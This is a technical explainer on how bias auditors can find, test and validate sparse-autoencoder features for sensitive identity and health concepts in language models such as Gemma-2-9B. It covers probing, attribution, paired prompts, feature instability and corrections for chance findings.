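# Features for sensitive identity and health concepts in language models, and how to use them in bias audits

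## What a feature is and what a bias audit asks

A bias audit of a language model checks whether the model treats or describes people differently because of their race, religion, sex, gender identity, disability or health. Most audits study only the model's output text. Since 2023, researchers have also had a practical way to study its internal activity, using sparse autoencoders to split that activity into thousands of separate features. Some of these features respond to words about sensitive concepts, meaning identities and health conditions that often attract stigma or that the law protects. An auditor can look up such a feature, see what it is linked to, and change it while the model runs to find out whether the answers change.

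Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that anyone can download and inspect, has a feature of this kind. It is number 7917 in a set of 16,384 at the model's layer 21, and it is listed in Neuronpedia, a searchable public catalogue of features with descriptions and example texts. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled it "references to transgender individuals and related societal attitudes". The feature is active on 0.109% of the tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) in the catalogue's sample text, or about one in 900. This share is called its activation density. The catalogue also lists the next words whose scores the feature raises most, including "transgender", "gender", "trans" and "bisexual".

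This shows an auditor that the model has a distinct internal signal for the concept and where to find it, but it isn't evidence of bias. The Neuronpedia entry for a similar feature in GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model from OpenAI, is more suggestive. Its promoted words include "bathroom", "restroom", "activists" and "genital", which the model presumably picked up from web pages arguing about who may use which toilet. The list is worth recording, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 small would ever treat a transgender person worse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same warning about the features for bias and deception found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, because a model can represent lying without actually lying.

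### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the list has 512 entries.

Reading such a list one entry, or "neuron", at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If an auditor found a neuron that seemed to represent religion, it would probably respond to a similar mix.

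Directions work better than single numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers along which some property of the text increases or decreases. If gender is a direction, a researcher can measure how strongly a word carries it by how far the word's numbers point that way, even though no single number stands for gender.

The leading explanation for why a model mixes concepts across neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has numbers to put them in. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more at nearly right angles. Using those extra directions causes interference, because one active property then looks like faint activity in others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five properties with two numbers.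 When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions, since rare properties are seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks. Still, a concept that appears on only one token in 900 seems rare enough to be stored this way.

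### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo this packing. It takes in an activation, rewrites it as a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, and rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the simplest version. The encoder is

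$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, each row of the matrix $M$ is a direction $f_i$ of length 1, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each unit $i$ is a feature (papers also say "latent"), and $c_i$ is its activation strength on that token. The decoder adds the directions back up, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

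Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes the network to use few features.

As a made-up example, let $x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)$, let every offset be −0.1, and let the dictionary (the full set of features) have a width of four.

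| Feature | Direction | Match with $x$ | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender identity | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| sport | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| medicine | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| courts | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.76 | 0 |

The match is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, which for gender identity is 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0. Two features remain active, gender identity at 1.9 and medicine at 0.9, and the decoder returns 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.9). The squared error is 0.02. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.28, so the loss is 0.30. Dropping the medicine feature would cut the penalty to 0.19 but raise the error to 1.01, giving a higher loss of 1.20. The first number in the activation goes up for both gender identity and sport, so taken alone it is a small example of the jumbled neuron.

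The names in the table are there to help the reader. Training uses only activations and a loss, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Templeton and colleagues use separate matrices for the encoder, $W^{enc}$, and the decoder, $W^{dec}$, and add a learned bias to the decoder's output. Their loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\Big]$$

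Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$, and the last factor is the length of the feature's direction. Without that factor, training could shrink the penalty by making strengths small and directions long. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the lengths at 1.

The Anthropic team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. An audit of these features could miss a bias carried in the remaining variance, which was up to 35% of the total. Larger dictionaries also contain more unused features. In the largest, about 65% of the features never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

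Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. They found a direction running from "she" to "he", with "nurse" and "receptionist" near the "she" end and "captain" and "architect" near the "he" end. To debias the embedding, they proposed deleting that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this by taking the 1,000 words most strongly associated with either gender before the deletion and sorting them into two clusters after it. The clusters still matched the original genders with 92.5% accuracy, against 99.9% before, because "nurse" had moved away from "she" but stayed close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The deletion had mostly hidden the bias from the original measure without removing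 it. Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provided open ones for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

### Decisions, associations and where to look for them

"Bias" covers at least two kinds of harm, which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes using a framework from the researcher Kate Crawford. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, as when a system refuses someone a loan or sends a patient to the back of the queue. Representational harm is in how a system portrays a group, as when it stereotypes the group, demeans it or leaves it out. Researchers have found representational harm much easier to study. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, lists four papers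 with techniques for allocational harms and more than forty for stereotyping.

A model's associations with a name are easier to measure than the name's effect on its decisions, but they may not predict that effect. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames and eight models. When asked to divide 100 probability points among outcomes such as the prestige of a person's university, seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, with gaps of up to 62 points. The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for these surnames. In five models, the effect on the score was small enough to count as equivalent to zero, within a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three gave imprecise or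 borderline results, with no consistent advantage for elite names. Across models, the strength of the association was only weakly correlated with the effect on decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but anyone who infers a decision from an association now needs to justify doing so.

Both of those measurements are made on outputs. An audit can also test a model's activations or features, but here too, information can be present without affecting the output. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell stereotyped answers from factual ones. They also estimated how much each layer's activations influenced the model's choice of answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did best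 at layer 15, while the influence peaked at the final layer. Across three models, the two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. An auditor who picks a layer because an identity is easy to read there may therefore miss the layers that most influence the answer.

Closing the gap requires intervening on the model and seeing what changes. The intervention can be ablation, which sets a feature to zero while the model runs, or steering, which raises or lowers a feature or direction. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) combines the two kinds of test by first finding a disparity in the outputs, then linking it to features, and then intervening on those features.

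### The paired-prompt test

The standard way to find a disparity in outputs is to give a model two prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, or in a proxy for it, and compare the answers. A proxy is information that stands in for the attribute without naming it, such as a first name or a postcode. The design comes from labour economics. In a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White, and found substantially different callback rates.

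The pairs need to be built with care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes the patient's gender and first name in each pair and keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies the same. It leaves 22 cases unpaired because swapping the patient's gender would make no clinical sense, as with pregnancy or prostate complaints. A separate run replaces the name with another from the same group, for example "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", to show roughly how much any change of name affects the answer.

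That last control turns out to be essential. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answer changed in 14.9% of them. Then they merely paraphrased a sentence in each question, and the answer changed in 14.1%. On the first figure alone one would have reported a gender bias, when the model was simply unstable. Their remedy is to pair every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens, and to compute for each prompt

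$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, $p_i'$ is the edited prompt and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. Only an average $\Delta$ clearly above zero counts as sensitivity to the attribute. When Yang and colleagues applied such comparisons to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The correction does not wipe out everything, since the same framework found a clear gender bias when models guessed occupations from short biographies. Counting changed answers is also a blunt measure: a "yes" that falls from 95% to 85% probability changes no answer, yet over thousands of applicants it could matter.

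The choice of cue is a further weakness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The cue affected the size of the measured bias and even its direction. A result from first names therefore can't be assumed to hold for other cues without testing them.

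### Group knowledge and stereotype

A real difference between paired answers may still be appropriate. Sickle cell disease is more common among people of African descent, and a model that raises it sooner for a Black patient with matching symptoms is using group knowledge, which is a true statement about a group applied to a question where it is relevant. A stereotype is a generalisation that the model applies to a person without evidence, or against it. In an example from Tumurchuluun and colleagues, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab by phone. Llama-3.1-8B was told in Dutch that the grandson was the one struggling with the app, but still answered that the grandfather was uncomfortable with the phone.

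A generalisation can be accurate and still be unacceptable to act on. A bank should not refuse an applicant because of their ethnic group's default rate, even if the rate is correct. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) therefore separate descriptive tests, which have a factual answer (the US draft applies to men only), from normative tests, which rest on a stated value (equal applicants should get equal loans). A third type, the correlation test, measures only which words are associated with which group, and does not settle whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing identical treatment can produce serious factual errors.

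Feature catalogues, like the early work on embeddings, supply evidence of correlation. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to produce the pair "nurse" and "surgeon" and the pair "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer", and people had to judge that the first was a stereotype and the second appropriate. A Neuronpedia entry for the newer Gemma-3-27B poses the same problem. The feature's label covers transgender and broader LGBTQ identities, and its list of positive words includes "AIDS" and "HIV". The entry prints its negative list without minus signs, so it is risky to treat one list as promoted words and the other as suppressed. HIV is more common among transgender women than in the general population, and the link could reflect that, the names of support organisations, or decades of stigma in the training text. To tell these apart, an auditor has to test how the link affects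 the model's output when a patient asks about testing and when a tenant applies for a flat.

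## Finding the features that respond to a sensitive concept

Open dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B have from about 16,000 to about a million features at a single layer, too many to read through. An auditor looking for features that respond to HIV, Islam or schizophrenia can search the feature labels, run prompts and list the features that become active, train a small classifier on the features, or rank features by how much they change the model's answer. These methods often find different features, so using more than one is worthwhile.

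### Searching the labels

Label search is the easiest method, since it takes minutes and requires no code. The auditor types "transgender" or "HIV" into a catalogue such as Neuronpedia, reads the example texts for each result, and records the model, layer, dictionary and feature number so that someone else can check it. This would be enough to find feature 7917 in Gemma-2-9B. The language model that wrote the labels could have used any of several words for a concept, so the search should also cover abbreviations, older clinical terms, slurs and closely related words such as "antiretroviral".

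A search of feature labels will miss a poorly labelled feature, so an empty result is only weak evidence that no relevant feature exists. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian items in a test dataset almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search for "Italy" would have missed it.

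Keyword search also requires knowing what to look for. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built a map for browsing instead. They took 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and had GPT-5-mini describe each one from the 16 texts that activated it most. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions, and they used these lists to draw a map that users can zoom into. Features far from any dense group may represent rare concepts. Their worked examples are punctuation marks and programming symbols, so it is unclear how well the map would work for religion or disability. The map also positions features by their descriptions, so a wrongly described feature ends up in the wrong place.

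### Running prompts and listing the active features

The next procedure starts without labels. The auditor writes a sentence that mentions the concept, runs the model on it, passes the activations through the sparse autoencoder, and lists the features that are most active on the relevant token.

Templeton and colleagues searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet mainly by giving it a prompt and looking at which features were most active on a particular word. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to that particular bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and the names of landmarks. Only the first is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. A sentence about a mosque would presumably also activate features for buildings and for the word "mosque".

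Often the features at the top of the list are even less relevant, such as features for syntax or punctuation. To filter these out, the Anthropic team used sets of prompts, keeping the features that were active on every prompt about the topic and dropping those that were also active on a set of contrast prompts. The results depend heavily on the contrast prompts. If prompts about HIV are compared with prompts about cooking, features for medicine in general will remain. Using the same sentences with "hepatitis" or "diabetes" in place of "HIV" as the contrast should remove most of those.

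The format of a prompt also affects how features respond. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 1,000 prompts through 27 dictionaries from eight models. They compared the effect of surrounding a prompt with irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper with the effect of making small edits to its punctuation and wording, and read the features at the same target words each time. In all 27 dictionaries, the added context and wrappers shifted the features more than the small edits did. A feature that an auditor finds with a bare sentence may therefore behave differently when the same words appear in a chat template or a hospital form.

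Mei and Ma chose features whose strength repeatedly changed in the same direction on some variants of a prompt, then checked them on others. On the new variants, these features changed in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same pool of candidates. Bias auditors should write each search prompt in several formats, including the one the deployed system uses, and hold some back for checking.

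### Training a sparse probe

An auditor who has labelled texts, such as hospital notes with the patient's race on record, can search more systematically by training a probe on the features. Kantamneni and colleagues give a simple recipe:

1. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one layer on the last token.
2. Pass each activation through the sparse autoencoder to get the feature strengths.
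3. For each feature, compute the gap between its average strength on texts with the attribute and on texts without it.
4. Keep the $k$ features with the largest gaps. They used 16 for probes that are easy to read and 128 for better accuracy.
5. Train a logistic regression on those features, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
6. Test it on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

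In symbols, the gap in step 3 is

$$g_i = \left|\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right|$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the texts with the attribute and $\bar z_i^{-}$ its average over the rest. The usual score for the finished probe is the AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random text with the attribute above a random text without it. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

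The gap in step 3 favours features that tend to have large activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that a strong but uninformative feature could outrank a weak but informative one. Rescaling each feature by its average activation helps when $k$ is below 32, and an auditor who wants a short list will usually choose a $k$ in that range.

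A probe has the advantage of a measured error rate, and it doesn't depend on a few hand-picked sentences. With $k=1$, it also scores each feature individually. On a dataset for classifying whether historical figures were male, the best single feature in Gemma-2-9B responded to "references to female individuals", so low activation indicated a male figure.

A probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish Obama-era headlines from others, the best feature, with an AUC of 0.782, had the label "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". A feature that responded mainly to full stops separated human from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with one. Similarly, a probe for race in hospital notes could detect the clinic, or a template that one department uses.

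A feature can also be much narrower than it looks. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. An auditor of a multilingual service should repeat the search in each language the service handles.

### Ranking features by their effect on the output

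All of these procedures look for features that accompany a concept. An auditor can instead start from the answer and ask which features push the model towards it. This requires a prompt that ends just where the model must answer, and two possible answers $A$ and $B$, such as "approve" and "deny". The exact method is to ablate the active features one at a time and record how the answer changes. With hundreds of them on every token this gets slow, so researchers usually start with an estimate called attribution:

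$$a_i = f_i(x)\;\, W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\cdot\nabla_x\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the model's scores for the two answers. The gradient $\nabla_x$ lists how fast their difference changes as each number in the activation increases. The formula multiplies the feature's strength by how far its direction points along that gradient.

In the made-up activation from earlier, the gender identity feature had a strength of 1.9 and the medicine feature 0.9. Suppose the gradient for "refer to a specialist" over "send home" is (0.1, 0.05, 0.8). Its dot product with the gender identity direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.10, so that feature's attribution is 1.9 × 0.10 = 0.19. Its dot product with the medicine direction (0, 0, 1) is 0.8, so that feature's attribution is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Although the gender identity feature is stronger, its estimated effect is about a quarter of the medicine feature's.

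Templeton and colleagues also found that attribution predicted a feature's effect better than activation strength did when Claude 3 Sonnet completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation strength. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution, but only three of the ten most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but the correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects across their case studies suggests that attribution is accurate enough for a first pass.

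Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of selecting features for demographic bias. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with races and genders, and professions with levels of education. They then selected the top 100 features per layer by attribution and, separately, by correlation with the demographic label, and ablated each set. Ablating the attribution features reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still match names to groups. For education, ablating the correlation features worked better, and ablating the attribution features made the bias worse. So even for bias in the output, an auditor can't assume that attribution gives the better list.

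Attribution needs access to the model's gradients, and its results hold only for the prompt and pair of answers tested. It also returns features that affect the answer but have little to do with the concept being studied. In the basketball example, changing the comparison answer brought up features related to trivia questions or place names in general, which may have only steered the model towards naming a city. In a lending audit, many of the top features will probably concern credit scores or the format of the reply. A sensible compromise is to use attribution to rank only the features that differ between paired prompts.

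### Why detecting a concept differs from changing the answer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an account of why these lists disagree. They distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next, and define a score for each. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, here called $K$. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens, $T$, that also appear in $K$:

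$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in K\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature sharply. They then find the token from $K$ that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{raised}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Raising it moderately had little effect, and raising it a lot made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair.

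The two roles differ in the "school" result because the model reads one word to predict another. After "HIV", the next token is more likely to be "positive" or "test" than "HIV" again, so a feature that responds to the word need not promote it. Across 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Both tended to be low in between, and few features scored high on both.

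Output scores are useful for choosing features to steer with, though perhaps less so than the headline result suggests. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, but this compares their results with the benchmark's original figures. In their own rerun, filtering raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the rankings aren't fully reliable either, because some sets that included lower-ranked features steered better than the top-ranked set.

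A more important limit for a bias audit is that the output score $S_{out}$ measures whether a feature makes the model write the tokens that feature promotes. A feature for HIV could make the model more likely to refuse a tenant and still have an output score near zero, because "refuse" isn't among the feature's 20 promoted tokens. The auditor should use $S_{out}$ to find features that change what the model talks about, and attribution or ablation on the decision to find features that change the decision.

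### Which concepts get a feature of their own

Sometimes every search fails to find a feature for a concept. Templeton and colleagues studied when this happens by checking their dictionaries for features for each concept in whole families, such as London's boroughs. They gave the model a short prompt naming each concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the five descriptions specifically indicated the concept. In the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even though the model could list all of them and name tens of streets in many.

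Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended mostly on how often the word for it occurs. The researchers took 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted each word in text resembling the training data. A dictionary became more than 50% likely to have a feature for a concept once the word's frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that are ever active). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

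If every feature is live, the rule gives smaller public dictionaries a threshold of roughly one token in 16,384 (61 per million) at a width of 16,384, and one in 131,072 (about 8 per million) at a width of 131,072. The table applies the rule to two diagnoses, with frequencies assumed for the example.

| Diagnosis | Assumed frequency | 16,384 features | 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 1 in 50,000 tokens | probably no feature (3 times too rare) | probably a feature |
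| schizoaffective disorder | 1 in 5 million tokens | almost certainly none (300 times too rare) | almost certainly none (38 times too rare) |

Applying the rule to diagnoses is a fairly large extrapolation. The rule comes from three dictionaries of a single Anthropic model, the smallest of which had about a million features, and none of the four categories was medical. Diagnoses also go by several names, so the concept is more frequent than any one word for it. Still, the rule gives an auditor a reason to expect features for depression or cancer, and to expect that a rare disorder may have none.

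That matters for reading *pSAE-chiatry*, a search for mental-health features in Gemma-2-2B. The author combined sparse autoencoders with psychiatric expertise and went through 25 layers of the model. The search found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. One of the suicide features was more active on prompts about suicide than on prompts about homicide, and raising a suicide feature changed the model's behaviour, so those finds have some support. (Twenty-nine features over 25 layers is about one per layer, so the count may include the same concept found again at successive depths.)

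The evidence doesn't support the author's conclusion that the missing features suggest critical gaps in the model's ability to handle complex psychiatric symptoms. "Mania" and "paranoia" are presumably much rarer in web text than "sad", and a dictionary can lack a feature for something the model has learned well, as with the London boroughs. A model can represent a specific thing by combining several general features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Mania could similarly be represented by a combination of features for high mood, sleeplessness and psychiatric illness. The information could also lie in the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a failed search for race features in mortgage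 prompts, even though steering showed that information about race affected the model's decisions.

To test whether Gemma-2-2B really has a gap, one could ask it to describe a manic episode or to tell manic patients from depressed ones in short case descriptions, and train a probe on its raw activations to make the same distinction. If all of these attempts failed, the evidence for a gap would be much more convincing.

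### Split, merged and absorbed features

When a dictionary does cover a concept, it may spread the concept across several features. As dictionaries grow, broad features split into narrower ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An auditor who ablates only one of the eleven will see a small effect and may wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the concept.

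Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, and use only one for the blue square. Training penalises active features, so it favours the combined features. To check for this in real dictionaries, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, which split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". By the same logic, a large dictionary might have features for Muslim women and for Muslim politicians, but none that covers Muslims in general.

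Using a smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because small dictionaries miss information. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 small into a smaller one. Features unlike any already in the smaller dictionary tended to make the rebuilt activations more accurate, so they carried information it had missed. The researchers recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

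Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the standard example, from Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion", because the narrow one already carries the information and training penalizes using both. Similarly, a feature for mental illness might respond to "bipolar disorder" and "anxiety" but not to "schizophrenia", if schizophrenia has its own feature. The general feature's label and top examples would look fine, but an auditor using it would see no effect for people with schizophrenia, the group that may face the most stigma.

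An auditor can detect this error by writing the same sentence with 20 or 30 terms that the concept should cover, recording the feature's strength on each, and checking which other features are active on the terms where it is inactive. Those features belong in the set too. Training the sparse autoencoder on more text does not reliably fix the error. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and the ones trained on fewer tokens often had less absorption.

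### Features that change between training runs

A more basic worry is that the feature might not exist in another dictionary for the same model. Training starts from random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much these matter by training pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of the two dictionaries one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once by the directions in the encoder and once by those in the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

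Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between training runs. The figure was 42% for a dictionary of about 32,000 features in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run. Older designs that penalise the sum of the features' strengths were more stable across runs than newer ones that fix the number of active features.

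The amount of training text also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. By the same strict test, only 2% of features in one design matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet these dictionaries did well on the usual measures of quality, rebuilding activations almost as well as the reference and predicting concepts from single features about as accurately. In another design, the closest match in the reference dictionary for a feature for medical words, particularly cancer and diseases, was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

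Ghosh and colleagues also cite a more reassuring finding from Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features carry little of the information the dictionary needs. These features fall into groups that together cover the same part of the activation space from one run to the next. Training seems to divide that part of the space into features differently each time. A result that holds for a whole group of related features is therefore more trustworthy than one that depends on a single feature.

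An auditor can check the result by repeating the search in a second, independently trained dictionary. Dictionaries with different widths or from different layers may not be independent if they belong to the same collection. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. If only one dictionary is available, the audit report should at least say so.

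### Chance findings

Searching thousands of features also produces false hits by chance. Suppose an auditor tests each of 16,384 features for a difference between texts about Black and White patients and accepts any result with p < 0.05. Even if no feature is connected with race, about 16,384 × 0.05 = 819 will pass. Across all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384 features per layer, about 34,000 will pass. A few of those will have labels that sound relevant, and people will remember them more than the rest.

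The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This is strict and will discard some real features. Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the race labels at random, repeat the entire search, and record the best score. Doing this a few hundred times gives the range of best scores expected by chance, and a real feature should beat at least 95% of them.

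Either way, the auditor should measure the chosen features again on new texts. The highest-scoring of 16,384 features scored well partly by chance, so its first score is nearly always too high.

These checks don't rule out features that are associated with the attribute for the wrong reason. The full-stop feature would pass any correction and perform well on new texts from the same dataset, because the AI texts in that dataset did end differently. To catch such features, the auditor needs texts from another source, or pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute.

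### Feature probes against plain probes

Features may not be necessary for detecting a concept, since a plain probe can classify the raw activation directly, without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared feature probes with plain probes on 113 datasets, choosing the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measuring it on separate test data. When they added feature probes to a set of five plain methods, feature probes were chosen for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes also gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

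Earlier studies reported better results for features, and the choice of baseline seems to explain much of the disagreement. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, feature probes beat plain probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when feature probes could use their strongest value from anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when plain probes could also draw on the whole text in a comparable way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes the conflicting results to differences in baselines, pooling and feature selection, and calls for a comparison that holds other factors fixed.

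Newer dictionaries haven't changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) tested a new design on the same 113 datasets and found only marginal gains over existing dictionaries. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples, and found that a dictionary of 262,000 features did worse than one of 16,000.

Their main result is that, with so few positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the average AUC of the best probes by about 0.05, compared with training on equal numbers of each. An auditor studying a rare condition, with only eight notes that mention mania, for example, should therefore keep the thousands of other notes in the training set.

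A plain probe is the better default for detecting whether a text concerns a sensitive attribute. Features add a breakdown into parts that an auditor can look up, label and ablate separately. This advantage is partly convenience, since Kantamneni and colleagues also traced the full-stop problem by running a plain probe over a large body of text and reading where it responded most.

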